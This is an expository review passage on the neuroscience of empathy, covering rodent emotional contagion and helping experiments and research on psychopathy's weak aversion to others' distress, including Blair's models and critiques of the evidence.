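*Audible pain squeaks can mediate emotional contagion across pre-exposed rats* (Packheiser, Soyman and colleagues, 2023) describes a squeak that rats make when they receive a shock. People can hear the squeak, which begins within 50 milliseconds and lasts as long as the shock. A few seconds later, the rat often freezes and calls at about 22 kilohertz, too high for people to hear. If rats had innate detectors that made these signs of distress frightening, an observer could react without any painful experience of its own.

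Kim and colleagues (2010), in *Social Transmission of Fear in Rats*, tested whether fear spreads between male rats that lived together. They trained one rat in each pair, the sender, to fear a tone by pairing it with shocks. The next day they put both rats in an unfamiliar chamber and played the tone. The sender froze and called, but a partner that had never been shocked kept exploring, and sometimes stepped over the sender or tried to burrow under it. Partners that had received three shocks while alone the day before froze when the sender did. They did not freeze at the tone when the rat beside them had not learned to fear it.

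The partners were reacting to sound. When Kim and colleagues destroyed the part of the thalamus that relays hearing to the rest of the forebrain, previously shocked partners hardly froze, although they could still see and smell the sender.

Atsak, Orre and colleagues (2011), in *Experience Modulates Vicarious Freezing in Rats*, found much the same in females. A witness sat behind a clear, perforated divider while its cage-mate received five shocks. Only witnesses that had previously received shocks froze significantly more than controls. They also spent more time than the other witnesses in the half of their compartment nearest the cage-mate. This is odd if another rat's distress is simply unpleasant, because they could have moved away. Fear also passed from the witness to the cage-mate, which froze more if its witness had received shocks before. Sanders, Mayford and Jeste (2013), in *Empathic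 Fear Responses in Mice*, found that observer mice froze at another mouse's shocks only if they had received a similar shock 24 hours earlier.

Inexperienced animals sometimes react to distress too, however. Packheiser and colleagues cite several studies in which observers that had never received a shock froze to some extent when another animal received many strong ones. These observers seemed to rely mainly on sight, whereas experienced observers respond more to sound. There may therefore be a weak innate reaction that experience strengthens. But "inexperienced" only means that the animal has never received a shock in the laboratory. Atsak and colleagues point out that their rats had already been flown in from the United States and lifted out of their cages by strangers, and may well have squealed at the time.

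### Learning from one's own cries

Kim and colleagues suggested that a rat learns what distress sounds mean by hearing itself. A shock frightens the rat and makes it cry out, so it hears the cry while it is afraid. A learned predictor of fear, probably in the amygdala, can then link the two and respond when another rat makes the same sound. Researchers call this *auto-conditioning*. It requires different rats' cries to sound much the same, but it doesn't require a rat to have any concept of another animal's feelings.

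To test the idea, Kim and colleagues briefly silenced the hearing relay with a local anesthetic while rats received their own shocks. The rats still froze and called, but the next day, with their hearing restored, they froze much less at another rat's distress. Among eight rats that received no anesthetic, those that began calling sooner during their own shocks also froze more at their partner's fear (a correlation of –0.78 between the delay before calling and later freezing). The correlation is weak evidence, because a generally more fearful rat might both call sooner and freeze more. The anesthetic experiment is better evidence that rats need to hear something during their own shocks, but the drug blocked every sound, so the experiment cannot show which one matters.

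The main rival explanation is *sensitization*, in which a shock makes a rat more easily frightened by many things, whether or not they accompanied the shock. Cruz, Heinemans and colleagues (2020), in *Freezing Displayed by Others Is a Learned Cue of Danger*, separated the two explanations by controlling whether rats froze. According to the Champalimaud Centre's summary, *Learning what's dangerous is costly* (2020), rats removed from the box right after a mild shock, before they could freeze, did not learn to treat another rat's freezing as a threat. Freezing without a shock was not enough either. Rats did learn when the researchers used light to make them freeze and paired the freezing with a shock.

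This is the best evidence for auto-conditioning, because sensitization should depend on the shock, not on whether the rat also froze. The light experiment also makes it unlikely that the first group failed to learn merely because it left the box early.

A rat that freezes stops rustling, so other rats can recognize freezing by the silence. The same group found that blocking one part of the auditory thalamus, where many neurons respond when a sound stops, kept rats from reacting to the silence. The reaction also depended on the lateral amygdala, where a rat learns to fear a tone. A rat thus seems to learn to fear another rat's silence with much the same brain circuits it uses to learn to fear a sound paired with a shock.

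The evidence about the 22-kilohertz call is less consistent. In one experiment, rats that had received shocks froze at a 22-kilohertz call but not at a 50-kilohertz call, which rats make in pleasant situations. General jumpiness from the shocks does not easily explain that difference. But Packheiser and colleagues also cite an experiment in which surgeons cut a nerve to the larynx to prevent rats from calling during their own shocks. These rats later froze at recorded calls as much as other rats did. The surgery did not silence every rat, but the result was the same when the animals were grouped by whether they had called. Unless hearing other sounds was enough, a rat does not have to hear its own call to become afraid of another rat's.

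The call is also not always what frightens the observer. Atsak and colleagues played recordings of 22-kilohertz calls to experienced and inexperienced rats, and neither group froze more than when it heard the same calls lowered in pitch. In a small follow-up, they played the complete recording, including the audible noises, and experienced rats froze more than inexperienced ones. *Dominance status predicts social fear transmission in laboratory rats* reports that most rats passed on fear without making 22-kilohertz calls, although among the ten that did call, those that called for longer tended to have observers that froze more the next day.

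The timing of these sounds may help explain the mixed results. A simple measure of how reliably a cue goes with a shock is

$$\Delta P = P(\text{cue}\mid\text{shock}) - P(\text{cue}\mid\text{no shock})$$

Packheiser and colleagues recorded ten rats during four shocks each. All 40 shocks produced a squeak, and none of the rats squeaked in the seconds before or after, so $\Delta P$ is 1. The 22-kilohertz calls never occurred during a shock, so their $\Delta P$ is negative. If the shock itself is the teaching signal, rats should learn to fear squeaks, and might even learn that the later calls mean the shock is over. If the teaching signal is the rat's fear, which outlasts the shock, the rat could also learn to fear the calls. Byrnes's version of the predictor fits the second case, because it uses the innate reaction itself as the teaching signal.

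Squeaks should therefore be the ideal sound for auto-conditioning, but tests have been inconclusive. Rats that had received shocks froze about as much at scrambled squeaks as at real ones, as sensitization predicts, but they gave more 22-kilohertz calls in response to the real ones, as auto-conditioning predicts. Packheiser and colleagues then tried replacing the rat's own squeak with a recording. They gave rats either a painful laser stimulus or a weak shock, neither of which made them squeak, and played a squeak at the same moment or at another time. The timing made no difference. But these milder experiences produced less fear of squeaks than ordinary shocks do, so there may have been too little learning to detect. The researchers suggest temporarily deafening rats during ordinary shocks instead.

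### Cells that respond to both rats' pain

The anterior cingulate cortex lies on the inner surface of each hemisphere, towards the front. In people, it becomes active both when they feel pain and when they see someone else in pain, but brain scans pool too many neurons to show whether the same cells respond in both cases. In *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat’s Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019) recorded from single cells to find out. Each rat watched another receive shocks, felt a painful laser on its own paw or tail, and heard a tone it had learned to fear.

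Of 73 cells that responded to at least one of these events, 59 responded more to the other rat's shocks than to a control in which the shock did not reach it. Twenty-eight of the 59 also responded when a laser caused the rat itself pain, whereas false positives alone would account for about three. Fourteen of the 59 responded to the frightening tone, but only three of those also responded to the laser, so most of the 28 cells that responded to both rats' pain were not simply signaling fear.

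The cells also appeared to encode both animals' pain in a similar way. A program trained to estimate the strength of the other rat's shocks from the cells' firing could use the same rule to estimate the strength of the observer's own pain. When the researchers deactivated the region with a drug, rats froze less while watching another rat get shocked but froze just as much at the tone. The region is therefore involved in contagion but is not needed for freezing in general.

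But the recordings do not show where the overlap comes from. All the observers had received shocks two to three weeks earlier, because they would have shown little distress otherwise. The cells could have acquired their responses to the other rat during that experience. Carrillo and colleagues also caution that the laser and the tone may have differed in how strongly they aroused the rats, not only in whether they caused pain or fear.

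Two further experiments, both in mice, traced where the cingulate signal goes. In 2018 Allsop and colleagues let mice watch another mouse receive shocks after a cue. Neurons that connect the cingulate cortex to the basolateral amygdala carried information about the cue's meaning. Inhibiting this connection impaired the observers' ability to learn to fear the cue, but it did not remove fear they had already learned. Yeh and colleagues found the same pattern when they silenced a midbrain source of the teaching signal for shocks. The cingulate signal may play a similar teaching role when another animal receives the shock.

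In 2021 Smith, Asada and Malenka found that a mouse became more sensitive to pain after spending an hour with a mouse that had an inflamed paw. Mice also became less sensitive after spending time with an injured mouse that had received morphine. Both effects depended on the connection from the cingulate cortex to the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward and pair bonding. The contagion of fear instead depended on the connection from the cingulate cortex to the amygdala. The contagion of different feelings therefore depends on partly separate connections, as one would expect if the brain predicts each innate reaction separately.

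None of this shows that the observer cares about the other animal. *Bidirectional cingulate-dependent danger information transfer across rats* distinguishes contagion from mimicry, in which one rat copies another's behavior but may not share its state. Freezing alone could be either, but observers in similar experiments also freeze when they return alone to the same place two days later, so they must have learned something about danger. The paper also uses simulations to argue that such fear could benefit rats for purely selfish reasons, because a group detects threats better than a single animal. In that study, rats reacted about as strongly to strangers as to familiar companions. Keysers and Gazzola (2023), in *Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents*, add that nobody can directly know what witnessing distress feels like to a rodent.

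### Giving up a lever that hurts a neighbor

A better test of motive is whether a rat will change its behavior when its actions hurt another. In 2020, Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues let rats choose between two levers that both gave a sucrose pellet. They then made each rat's preferred lever also shock a rat in the next compartment. On average, rats used that lever less, though some hardly changed. The effect did not depend on whether the two rats knew each other, and it was stronger in rats that had received shocks themselves. Deactivating the anterior cingulate cortex reduced the effect.

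The researchers then increased the food from the harmful lever. Rats still used it less when it gave two pellets and the other lever gave one. *Exploring rodent prosociality*, a 2025 review, reports that the effect faded when the harmful lever gave three. If a shock to the neighbor is as bad for the rat as losing $c$ pellets, a harmful lever that gives $n$ pellets is worth $n - c$ and the safe one is worth 1. A rat that always took the better option would avoid harm at $n = 2$ but not at $n = 3$ if $c$ were between 1 and 2. This doesn't measure $c$, because the rats varied and mostly used the harmful lever less without abandoning it.

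In that experiment, a rat could earn food without shocking its neighbor. The review also describes a replication by Hess and colleagues that removed this option. One lever gave food and shocked the neighbor, and the other did neither. Females tended to deliver more shocks for food than males.

The results show that another rat's pain can act as a punishment, which freezing alone does not show. But a rat might avoid the lever because squeaks are loud or because they mean danger, and in either case a recording would work as well as a rat in pain. Researchers raised this objection long before the lever experiment. In 1963 Lavery and Foley found that rats would press a bar to turn off recorded squeals, but would press it at least as much to turn off white noise. The newer effect was stronger in rats that had felt shocks, which makes annoyance a less likely explanation, because a noise should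 be just as annoying to rats without that experience. The rats may still have avoided the lever because they feared for themselves.

Other findings suggest that rats can also be relieved when another rat is hurt instead of them. In *Rat behavior and dopamine release are modulated by conspecific distress*, lights signaled whether a rat or its neighbor was about to receive a shock. The rat froze more when it was the target, but no more when its neighbor was shocked than when neither was. Its dopamine release increased when the neighbor received the shock instead, which looks more like relief than sympathy. The rats also showed some signs of concern, giving up some rewards that would have harmed the neighbor.

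### Freeing a trapped companion

In 2011 Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason reported that rats would free a companion from a trap. They put a rat in an arena with its cage-mate, which was shut in a narrow plastic tube whose door opened only from outside. The free rat had not been trained to open it. Over 12 daily sessions, 23 of the 30 rats learned to open the door, compared with 5 of 40 in control conditions such as an empty tube or one with a toy rat inside. The rats that learned to open the door became faster with practice.

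The researchers then offered a second tube containing five chocolate chips. Rats opened the two tubes about equally quickly. They could have eaten all the chocolate before freeing the other rat, but they often left some, and the freed rat got about one and a half chips on average.

A rat's willingness to free another rat depends on which rats it has lived with. In 2014 Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues found that white rats freed white strangers but not strangers of a black-and-white strain. After two weeks of living with one black-and-white rat, they freed strangers of that strain as well. White rats raised from birth with black-and-white foster families freed black-and-white strangers but not white ones. What they had learned about other rats seems to have outweighed any influence of their genes or their own appearance.

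A 2016 study by the same group tested whether the free rat has to feel distress. Rats that received midazolam, a drug that reduces anxiety, opened the door for a trapped companion less often. They still opened it for chocolate, so the drug had not just made them too drowsy or clumsy. Another drug, which blocks some bodily effects of stress without entering the brain, did not reduce helping. This suggests that some kind of agitation in the brain makes rats help. Too much agitation seems to get in the way, because the rats whose stress hormone rose most near the trapped companion helped least.

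### Concern or the wish for company

Rats like to be with other rats, and opening the tube gives them a companion. In 2014 Silberberg and colleagues argued that this was enough to explain the behavior. They changed the apparatus so that the trapped rat came out either into the free rat's chamber or into a separate one. Rats opened the door readily when this led to contact but became slower when it did not.

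Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues had run a similar test in 2011, and their rats kept opening the door even though the companion emerged into a different arena. But those rats had already learned that opening the door led to contact, and Silberberg and colleagues suggested that they continued out of habit. The order of the conditions therefore matters, and a decisive experiment needs rats that have never gained company by helping.

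In 2015, Sato and colleagues put a rat in a shallow pool, which rats dislike, and let its cage-mate open a door so it could escape to a dry area. Rats soon learned to open the door for a soaked companion but did not open it for one that was dry and not in distress, which suggests that they were not seeking only company. Rats that had been in the water themselves learned faster, and when there was also a door to food, they usually helped first. In Cox and Reichel (2020), rats learned to pull a chain that let a companion out of the water into a separate compartment, even though they could not join it afterwards.

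These results are evidence against the idea that rats free a companion only for its company, but the rats may still be acting only to end their own discomfort. A soaked companion may be noisy and frightening until it is let out. Carvalheiro and colleagues tested this in 2019 by giving the free rat a dark compartment to hide in, since rats dislike bright open spaces. All but one of the rats that could hide still learned to free their trapped companion, although they took longer than rats without a hiding place.

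The rats' delay before eventually helping suggests that escape satisfies only part of the motive. In the same experiment, how much the trapped rat struggled made no difference to how quickly the free rat opened the door, which is hard to reconcile with explanations based on distress. More exploration by either rat was associated with faster opening. Being with a lively companion may be a large part of the attraction after all, at least in the tube experiments. The water experiments provide better evidence of helping, because they compared a distressed companion with one that was not distressed.

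### Mice and unconscious companions

In February 2025, two papers in *Science* described mice tending companions that were unconscious from anesthesia. Wenjian Sun and colleagues at the University of Southern California found that the mice first sniffed and groomed the companion, then bit its mouth and pulled out its tongue. They spent nearly half of a 13-minute test tending the companion. Pulling the tongue helped open the airway, and companions treated this way woke sooner. When the experimenters had put an object in the companion's mouth, the mice usually removed it. The mice stopped tending the companion when it began to move.

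Oxytocin neurons in the hypothalamus responded differently to unconscious and active companions. When the researchers interfered with these neurons or with oxytocin signaling, the mice did much less of the forceful tending. Fangmiao Sun, Wu and Hong at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported similar behavior and found that it depended on the medial amygdala, where oxytocin helps mice recognize one another. The mice treated unconscious companions differently from awake, stressed ones, and activity in this region also differed between the two. A third group, Cao and colleagues, traced the faster waking to a pathway from the tongue to an arousal center in the brainstem.

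Researchers disagree about whether this is care or curiosity. A motionless mouse is unusual, and mice investigate unusual things with their mouths. Prodding and biting may wake the companion sooner, whatever their purpose. The mice stop when the companion moves, but this doesn't help decide between the two explanations, because a moving mouse is no longer unusual and may also resist having its tongue pulled.

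The strongest evidence against plain curiosity is that mice did more of the forceful tending for familiar companions, whereas they normally investigate strangers more. But the fact that tending reliably helps the companion does not show that the mouse intends to help. A mother rat stimulates her newborn pups' breathing by licking them, presumably without understanding respiration, and evolution could have produced a similar routine for an unresponsive companion. Researchers could test whether a mouse is working towards recovery by preventing it from touching the companion and seeing whether it learns another action that wakes the companion, such as pressing a lever.

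In these experiments, unlike all the others, the mouse being tended is unconscious, so it does not squeak, struggle or feel pain. This matters for the three accounts because the helper has no distress to catch or recognize. The tending may instead begin with an innate or learned response to a body that fails to react.

### The rodent evidence and the three accounts

The contagion experiments favor generalization from one's own pain over association, at least as an explanation of fear. Kim and colleagues shocked the rats alone, so the rats could not have learned during the shocks to associate another rat's cries with danger to themselves. They applied what they had learned about their own distress to the other rat's. The cingulate cells that respond both to an animal's own pain and to another's also provide the kind of overlap that Millidge's account requires.

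The same recordings support part of Byrnes's objection to Millidge. Of the 59 cells that responded to the other rat's shocks, 31 did not respond when a laser caused the observer pain. Some of those 31 may respond to the observer's own pain from a shock but not from the laser's heat, so the figure is only a rough guide. Still, a rat's brain probably has enough information to learn that another rat's pain does not hurt the observer. The cingulate response to the other rat's shocks weakened between the first five trials and the last five, while the response to the observer's own pain did not. Unlearning would produce this pattern, but so would a loss of interest, and the response to the learned tone also weakened.

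Generalization explains the choice of whom to help less well. Millidge expects more concern for those who resemble the observer, but the fostered white rats freed rats of the strain they had grown up with and not their own. The association account explains this easily, because those rats had been warm, fed and in company among black-and-white rats all their lives. It also fits Silberberg and colleagues' result, in which helping depends on the reward that follows. It explains less well why rats learned to rescue a companion from water without gaining its company, although earlier good experiences with cage-mates could have given the companion's relief some value of its own.

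Byrnes's account fits the difference between contagion and helping fairly well. Rats can catch fear from strangers, but whether they free a trapped stranger depends on whether they are familiar with its strain, as if the brain first detects distress and then adjusts its response to who is suffering. In 2021 Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues found a similar division in brain activity. Frontal and insular areas were active whether the trapped rat's strain was familiar or not, while the nucleus accumbens was more active for the familiar strain, and its activity was related to helping. The lever experiment fits less well because familiarity made no difference in it.

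However, the rodent experiments so far fit his account without testing the gate that sets it apart from the others. A rat that has learned to fear silence needs only an ordinary predictor and a sound, not a brief withdrawal of attention from its own body. Millidge's suggestion of a second region that distinguishes friends from enemies does not require such a withdrawal either.

As with people, the test is whether the reaction fades with repetition, but in rats researchers could compare it with an ordinary learned fear. They could use shocks to teach one rat to fear another rat's distress and a second rat to fear a tone, then expose each to its cue equally often for weeks without harming it. If the two fears faded equally fast, a gate would not be protecting the fear of distress from correction. If the fear of distress lasted much longer while the rat was still paying attention to the cue,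 ordinary generalization would be hard to defend as the explanation. Each exposure would require a companion in real distress or a recording realistic enough to pass for one, and the rat should not be able to hide.

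## Psychopathy and the failure of distress to become aversive

In some people, the reaction to another person's pain seems to be weak from childhood. *Psychopathy* is a personality disorder that combines a lack of guilt, empathy and attachment to others with impulsive and antisocial behavior. Many people with psychopathy can tell quite accurately what somebody else feels. One of them might understand the news about Anna's leg as well as the woman on the telephone does, yet feel almost nothing. Researchers cannot silence a person's neurons to find out why another's pain matters to her, but if they knew which part of the connection between concept and reaction is weak in people with psychopathy, they would learn something about how it works in everyone else.

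### Diagnosis and measurement

The standard measure of psychopathy in adults is Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). A trained assessor interviews the person, reads their prison or hospital file, and scores 20 items from 0 to 2. North American researchers usually require a score of at least 30 out of 40 for a diagnosis. Factor 1 of the checklist covers personality, including callousness, shallow emotions and manipulativeness, and Factor 2 covers an impulsive, antisocial way of life. Blair (2007) points out in *The amygdala and ventromedial prefrontal cortex in morality and psychopathy* that the more common diagnosis of antisocial personality disorder focuses on behavior and leaves out the emotional side.

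Researchers usually measure what they call *callous-unemotional traits* in children through ratings by parents, teachers or the children themselves. According to *The anatomy of empathy*, the American psychiatric manual DSM-5 uses the label "limited prosocial emotions" for children who have these traits together with seriously antisocial behavior. A study of about 3,500 pairs of twins put the heritability of the traits at 67% at age seven, though we can't tell from this figure how genes influence them. Blair doubts that abuse is the basic cause, because abuse and neglect tend to make the amygdala more responsive to threats, while psychopathy seems to involve a less responsive amygdala.

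### Blair's violence inhibition model

James Blair, a British psychologist, proposed his first explanation in 1995. He started from the observation that many animals stop attacking an opponent that signals submission, as when a dog bares its throat, and suggested that people have a similar mechanism. Blair, Marsh and colleagues, in *Neuro-cognitive systems involved in morality*, describe how it would lead to moral feeling:

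1. A child hits another child, who looks sad or frightened.
2. These signs activate an innate mechanism, which raises the first child's arousal, draws his attention and switches on the brainstem's response to threat. He usually freezes, so the attack stops.
3. The reaction comes just after the blow, so his brain links it to the idea of hitting.
4. After enough repetitions, the idea of hitting someone becomes unpleasant in itself, and he tends to avoid doing it even when no victim is in sight.

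This is the same kind of learning as in the spider example, but here distress provides the teaching signal and the thought of an act is the input. Blair argued that in psychopathy the thought never becomes unpleasant. There is some evidence for the second step. *Deficits in emotional cognition among individuals with conduct disorder*, a 2024 review, cites a study in which a sad face stopped children's aggression.

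In *Understanding the development of the psychopathic individual*, Blair doubts that punishment by parents is what teaches children not to hurt others. A smack usually comes late, and only when the parent is there, so the child may learn to fear the parent instead of the act. The victim's distress is present almost every time the child hurts someone. Blair also cites a 1997 study by Wootton and colleagues, in which good parenting was associated with less antisocial behavior in most children but not in callous ones.

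Blair tested the model with a distinction that children make from about the age of three. They say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting would be wrong even without a rule. They seem to judge by whether there is a victim. When Smetana told children in 1985 that somebody "has done dool", a nonsense word, they treated it as a moral offense if it made another child cry and as rule-breaking if the teacher scolded the culprit. Blair found that psychopathic offenders distinguished the two kinds of offense less clearly than other offenders did. But in 2012 Aharoni and colleagues gave offenders a list of acts and told them in advance how many of the acts other people considered wrong even without a rule. The offenders' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they identified those acts. Psychopathic offenders may know the distinction but not bother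 to apply it.

The philosopher Shaun Nichols raised a different objection, that earthquakes cause distress too, yet nobody thinks they are morally wrong. Blair and colleagues concede that the first model could not explain this. They now say people judge an act wrong, not merely bad, when it gives them this unpleasant feeling and they believe someone intended the harm.

### The later model

Blair's later model replaces the special mechanism for violence with the amygdala's general ability to link things with reward or punishment. The amygdala associates an act with the victim's fear or sadness and sends information about the expected outcome to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps people choose between actions. A person about to hurt somebody then expects something unpleasant and usually chooses differently. In psychopathy, the amygdala forms this association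 poorly, and the prefrontal region may also work badly.

Unlike the first model, this one predicts that people with psychopathy will have trouble learning from other punishments, such as shocks or lost money. But Blair doesn't claim that they lack a working amygdala, since they do well on some tasks that seem to need it, such as judging a person's state of mind from the eyes.

Both models assume that signs of distress are innately unpleasant. This may be wrong, because most rats in the experiments froze at another rat's distress only after being shocked themselves. If children also learn to dislike signs of distress partly through their own pain, a child who learns poorly from pain would have a weak teaching signal as well as a weak response to it.

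### Reactions to distress, fearful faces and punishment

Blair and colleagues (1997), in *The psychopathic individual*, measured how much prisoners sweated while looking at pictures. The 18 prisoners with psychopathy reacted less to pictures of people in distress than 18 other prisoners did. The groups did not differ significantly in their reactions to threatening pictures, such as a pointed gun, or to neutral ones. Levenston and colleagues reported a similar contrast in 2000 when they measured how strongly prisoners blinked at a sudden noise. Scenes of victims weakened the blink in prisoners with psychopathy but strengthened it in other prisoners.

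The evidence on recognizing fear covers many more people. In 2008 Marsh and Blair combined 20 studies of antisocial groups and found a particular difficulty with fearful faces, which they could not explain by those faces being harder to recognize. In 2012 Dawel and colleagues combined 26 studies of psychopathy itself and found a broader problem that extended to happiness and surprise, and to voices as well as faces. *Callous–Unemotional Traits and Emotion Perception Accuracy and Bias in Youths*, a 2024 study of 293 middle-school students, linked callous traits to poorer recognition of both fear and anger. A general difficulty with emotions fits Blair's models less well than a specific one, because an angry face is not a sign that one has hurt somebody.

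People with psychopathy also react weakly to their own punishment. Blair describes experiments in which prisoners listened to a countdown to an electric shock. Most sweated more as the shock approached, while those with psychopathy sweated less and started later. Since 1957, several groups have reported that people with psychopathy learn more slowly to fear a signal that comes before something painful. Geurts, von Borries and colleagues (2022), in *Psychopathic tendency in violent offenders is associated with reduced aversive Pavlovian inhibition*, found that cues for something unpleasant inhibited actions less in violent offenders with strong psychopathic tendencies.

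In another common task, responding to some numbers earns money and responding to others loses it. Newman and Kosson reported in 1986 that offenders with psychopathy went on responding to the losing numbers more often than other offenders did. But when the task involved only losses, they did as well as the others. They could apparently learn from punishment when no reward competed for their attention.

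### Attention, learning or a gate

At least three faults could keep distress from becoming aversive. A child might fail to notice it, learn too little from it, or learn normally while some gate keeps the learned reaction from having an effect. A small version of the learning rule helps to separate them. Suppose a boy notices the victim's distress with probability $q$, his innate reaction to noticed distress has strength $\lambda$, and he learns at rate $\alpha$. If unnoticed distress gives a teaching signal of 0, the average unpleasantness attached to the thought of hitting after $n$ incidents is

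$$w_n = q\lambda\left[1 - (1-\alpha)^n\right]$$

| Fault | After 20 incidents | After 60 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| None ($q = 1$, $\lambda = 1$, $\alpha = 0.1$) | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| He notices half of the distress | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| His innate reaction is half as strong | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| He learns at half the rate | 0.64 | 0.95 |

A boy who only learned slowly would eventually nearly catch up with other children, so lasting callousness suggests either very poor learning or some other fault. Failing to notice distress and reacting weakly to it produce the same behavior, so experimenters have to change one and see what happens to tell them apart. A gate would leave $w$ intact and reduce only its effect, so opening the gate should restore the reaction at once, without further learning.

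In 2006, Dadds and colleagues tested whether directing boys' attention to the eyes changed how well they recognized fear. They showed boys in Sydney schools photographs of faces for two seconds each and asked which emotion each face expressed. Among the first 33 boys, those with more callous traits recognized fear less well (a correlation of –0.52, though with so few boys the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about –0.2 to –0.7). In a second group of 65, the correlation was –0.36. It disappeared (0.05) when the boys were told to look at the eyes, then partly returned (–0.24) when they looked at the mouth. Practice cannot explain the improvement in the eye condition, because the mouth condition came last.

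Eye tracking supports this result. *Reduced eye gaze explains "fear blindness" in childhood psychopathic traits* (2008) reports that boys with strong traits looked less at the eyes, and that the more often these boys looked at the eyes first, the better they recognized fear (a correlation of 0.50). The habit may start at home, since *Love, eye contact and the developmental origins of empathy v. psychopathy* (2012) reports that callous children made little eye contact with their mothers, regardless of how harsh their mothers were or how their mothers felt about them. A child who seldom looks at eyes would miss many signs of distress, which corresponds to a low $q$ in the model.

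But a boy who looks at the eyes and correctly answers "fear" may still not care that the person is afraid. Poor attention to the eyes may also be a result of the underlying fault rather than its cause. In 2005 Adolphs and colleagues found that a woman with damage to both amygdalae failed to recognize fear because she did not look at people's eyes, and that she too improved when told to look at them. If the amygdala normally draws the gaze to the eyes, a boy with a less responsive amygdala would look at them less because they interest him less.

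The best evidence for a gate comes from an experiment by Meffert and colleagues (2013), described in *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*. Eighteen offenders with psychopathy and 26 other men lay in a brain scanner and watched clips of hands, some of which were being hurt. They watched first without special instructions and then while trying to feel what the person in the clip felt. Finally, the researchers did similar things to the participants' own hands. During the first viewing, the offenders showed less activity than the other men in regions that respond when such things happen to one's own hands. When they tried to empathize, the difference shrank considerably.

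This is hard to explain if the offenders had never learned the connection, because an instruction can't activate a connection that doesn't exist. It fits a gate that normally stays closed, which might be the brief shift away from one's own body in Byrnes's account of sympathy. But an instruction to empathize also makes people look more closely, so attention could explain the result too. A third set of trials, in which participants describe each injury in detail without trying to feel it, would help separate these explanations. The scans also can't show whether the offenders found the clips unpleasant, since a person can vividly imagine someone else's pain without being distressed by it.

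Other work also distinguishes what people with psychopathy do from what they can do. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* points out that most earlier experiments recorded only how people reacted while passively watching, and so could not show that they were unable to respond emotionally. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites a study by Drayton and colleagues in which psychopathic offenders could deliberately take another person's perspective but did so less automatically. The task concerned what another person could see, not what that person felt, so the difference may not be specific to distress.

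None of the three faults explains all the findings. An attention fault explains the eye-gaze results and why offenders learned normally when nothing competed with punishment for their attention. It less easily explains why they sweat less during a countdown to their own shock, unless they can turn their attention away from that too. A general learning fault predicts the slow fear conditioning but not the effect of asking people to empathize. Different people may also have the same diagnosis for different reasons.

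### Low arousal

Byrnes speculates that the basic difference in psychopathy may be low arousal. He proposes that social events affect people with Factor 1 personality traits only weakly, so they feel faint guilt and shame where others feel them strongly. People with Factor 2 behavior may find almost everything dull, and may take risks or hurt others for stimulation. He prefers to view psychopathy as an unusual level of arousal rather than a broken mechanism.

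In his formula for social reward, lowering one's own arousal from 0.8 to 0.1 shrinks the effect of a close friend's pain from –0.72 to –0.09. This weaker response could also explain why perspective-taking becomes less automatic. Most people may practice imagining others' points of view because it feels rewarding, so someone who gets no reward from it would never form the habit.

The formula implies that low arousal should weaken pleasure at an enemy's pain as much as sorrow at a friend's, so cruelty in psychopathy would need a separate explanation. Byrnes's appeal to stimulation-seeking could provide one, but adding it makes the idea harder to test.

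The physiological evidence for low arousal is mixed. Blair and Morton (1995), in *Putting cognition into sociopathy*, called it "at best, equivocal". Lorber's 2004 meta-analysis of 95 studies found lower skin conductance in psychopathy, both at rest and during tasks, but linked low resting heart rate to aggression and conduct problems, not to psychopathy. The normal reactions to threatening pictures in Blair's experiment also count against a general reduction in arousal, though 18 people per group is too few to rule out a moderate difference.

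### Doubts about the evidence

Reviews of brain scans have probably made the case for an abnormal brain in psychopathy look stronger than it is. *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?* (Jalava, Griffiths and colleagues, 2021) examined 38 studies that used scans to compare brain structure with PCL-R psychopathy scores. Of the 791 effects in these studies, 64% were null, meaning the researchers found no significant difference. In 45 reviews of the same literature, only 9% of the reported effects were null. Reviews that recommended using such findings in court were no more accurate than the rest.

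Many of these studies were small, so their null results don't prove that no difference exists. The 2025 paper *Associations of brain structure with psychopathy* describes a meta-analysis that could include only seven studies, and their results often disagreed. Jalava and colleagues also left out studies of brain *activity*, which matter more to Blair's account. A 2025 review of such studies, *Psychophysiology of facial emotion recognition in psychopathy dimensions and oxytocin’s role*, found reduced activation in six of seven studies of emotional faces, but the affected regions were spread widely over the brain. When Deming and colleagues reviewed structural and functional scans of the amygdala in 2022, most results were null.

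Some recent work also makes the behavioral findings look weaker. *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types* (Eisenbarth, Carrington and colleagues, 2025) combined 131 effects from eight studies and found no association between psychopathy and performance on emotional tasks. It included only studies that measured psychopathy by both clinical assessment and questionnaire, which excluded most of the literature, and it analyzed no brain scans or bodily reactions. The result therefore challenges claims about how people with psychopathy recognize emotions and make decisions, but it provides little evidence about whether they find another person's distress unpleasant.

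Larger studies of young people raise similar doubts about fear recognition. *Emotion Recognition Deficits in Children and Adolescents with Psychopathic Traits*, a 2024 review, includes a study of 1,252 young people, 542 of them with conduct disorder, the diagnosis for seriously antisocial children. Those with conduct disorder who recognized emotions poorly were no more likely to be callous than those who recognized them well. Poor recognition may therefore be common among antisocial children in general, and the strong correlations in the Sydney experiments may be partly due to small samples.

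Researchers may also not all be studying the same condition. Eisenbarth and colleagues cite evidence that questionnaire scores for the core personality traits share less than 3% of their variance with clinical ratings of the same traits (a correlation below about 0.17). Even researchers who use the PCL-R choose different thresholds, and the 2025 study of brain structure accepted scores of 20 and above. A lack of empathy also counts toward the PCL-R score, so finding that high scorers lack empathy partly repeats the diagnosis. The bodily measures and the effects of instructions provide new information.

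### Understanding without concern

The ability to work out what others think and believe and the tendency to find their suffering unpleasant can vary at least partly independently. Blair and Morton report that people with psychopathy did well on difficult tests of this ability, even though signs of distress did not arouse them. Autistic children show nearly the reverse pattern. They often struggle to work out what others believe, but Blair found in 1996 that they distinguish harming someone from breaking a rule.

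A learned concept of distress therefore does not supply a motive by itself. A person who has the concept without the aversive signal could even use it to manipulate someone. However, Blair reports that psychopathic adults understood stories about happiness, sadness and embarrassment but had more trouble with stories about guilt. Perhaps some concepts remain incomplete in a person who has never had the corresponding feeling.

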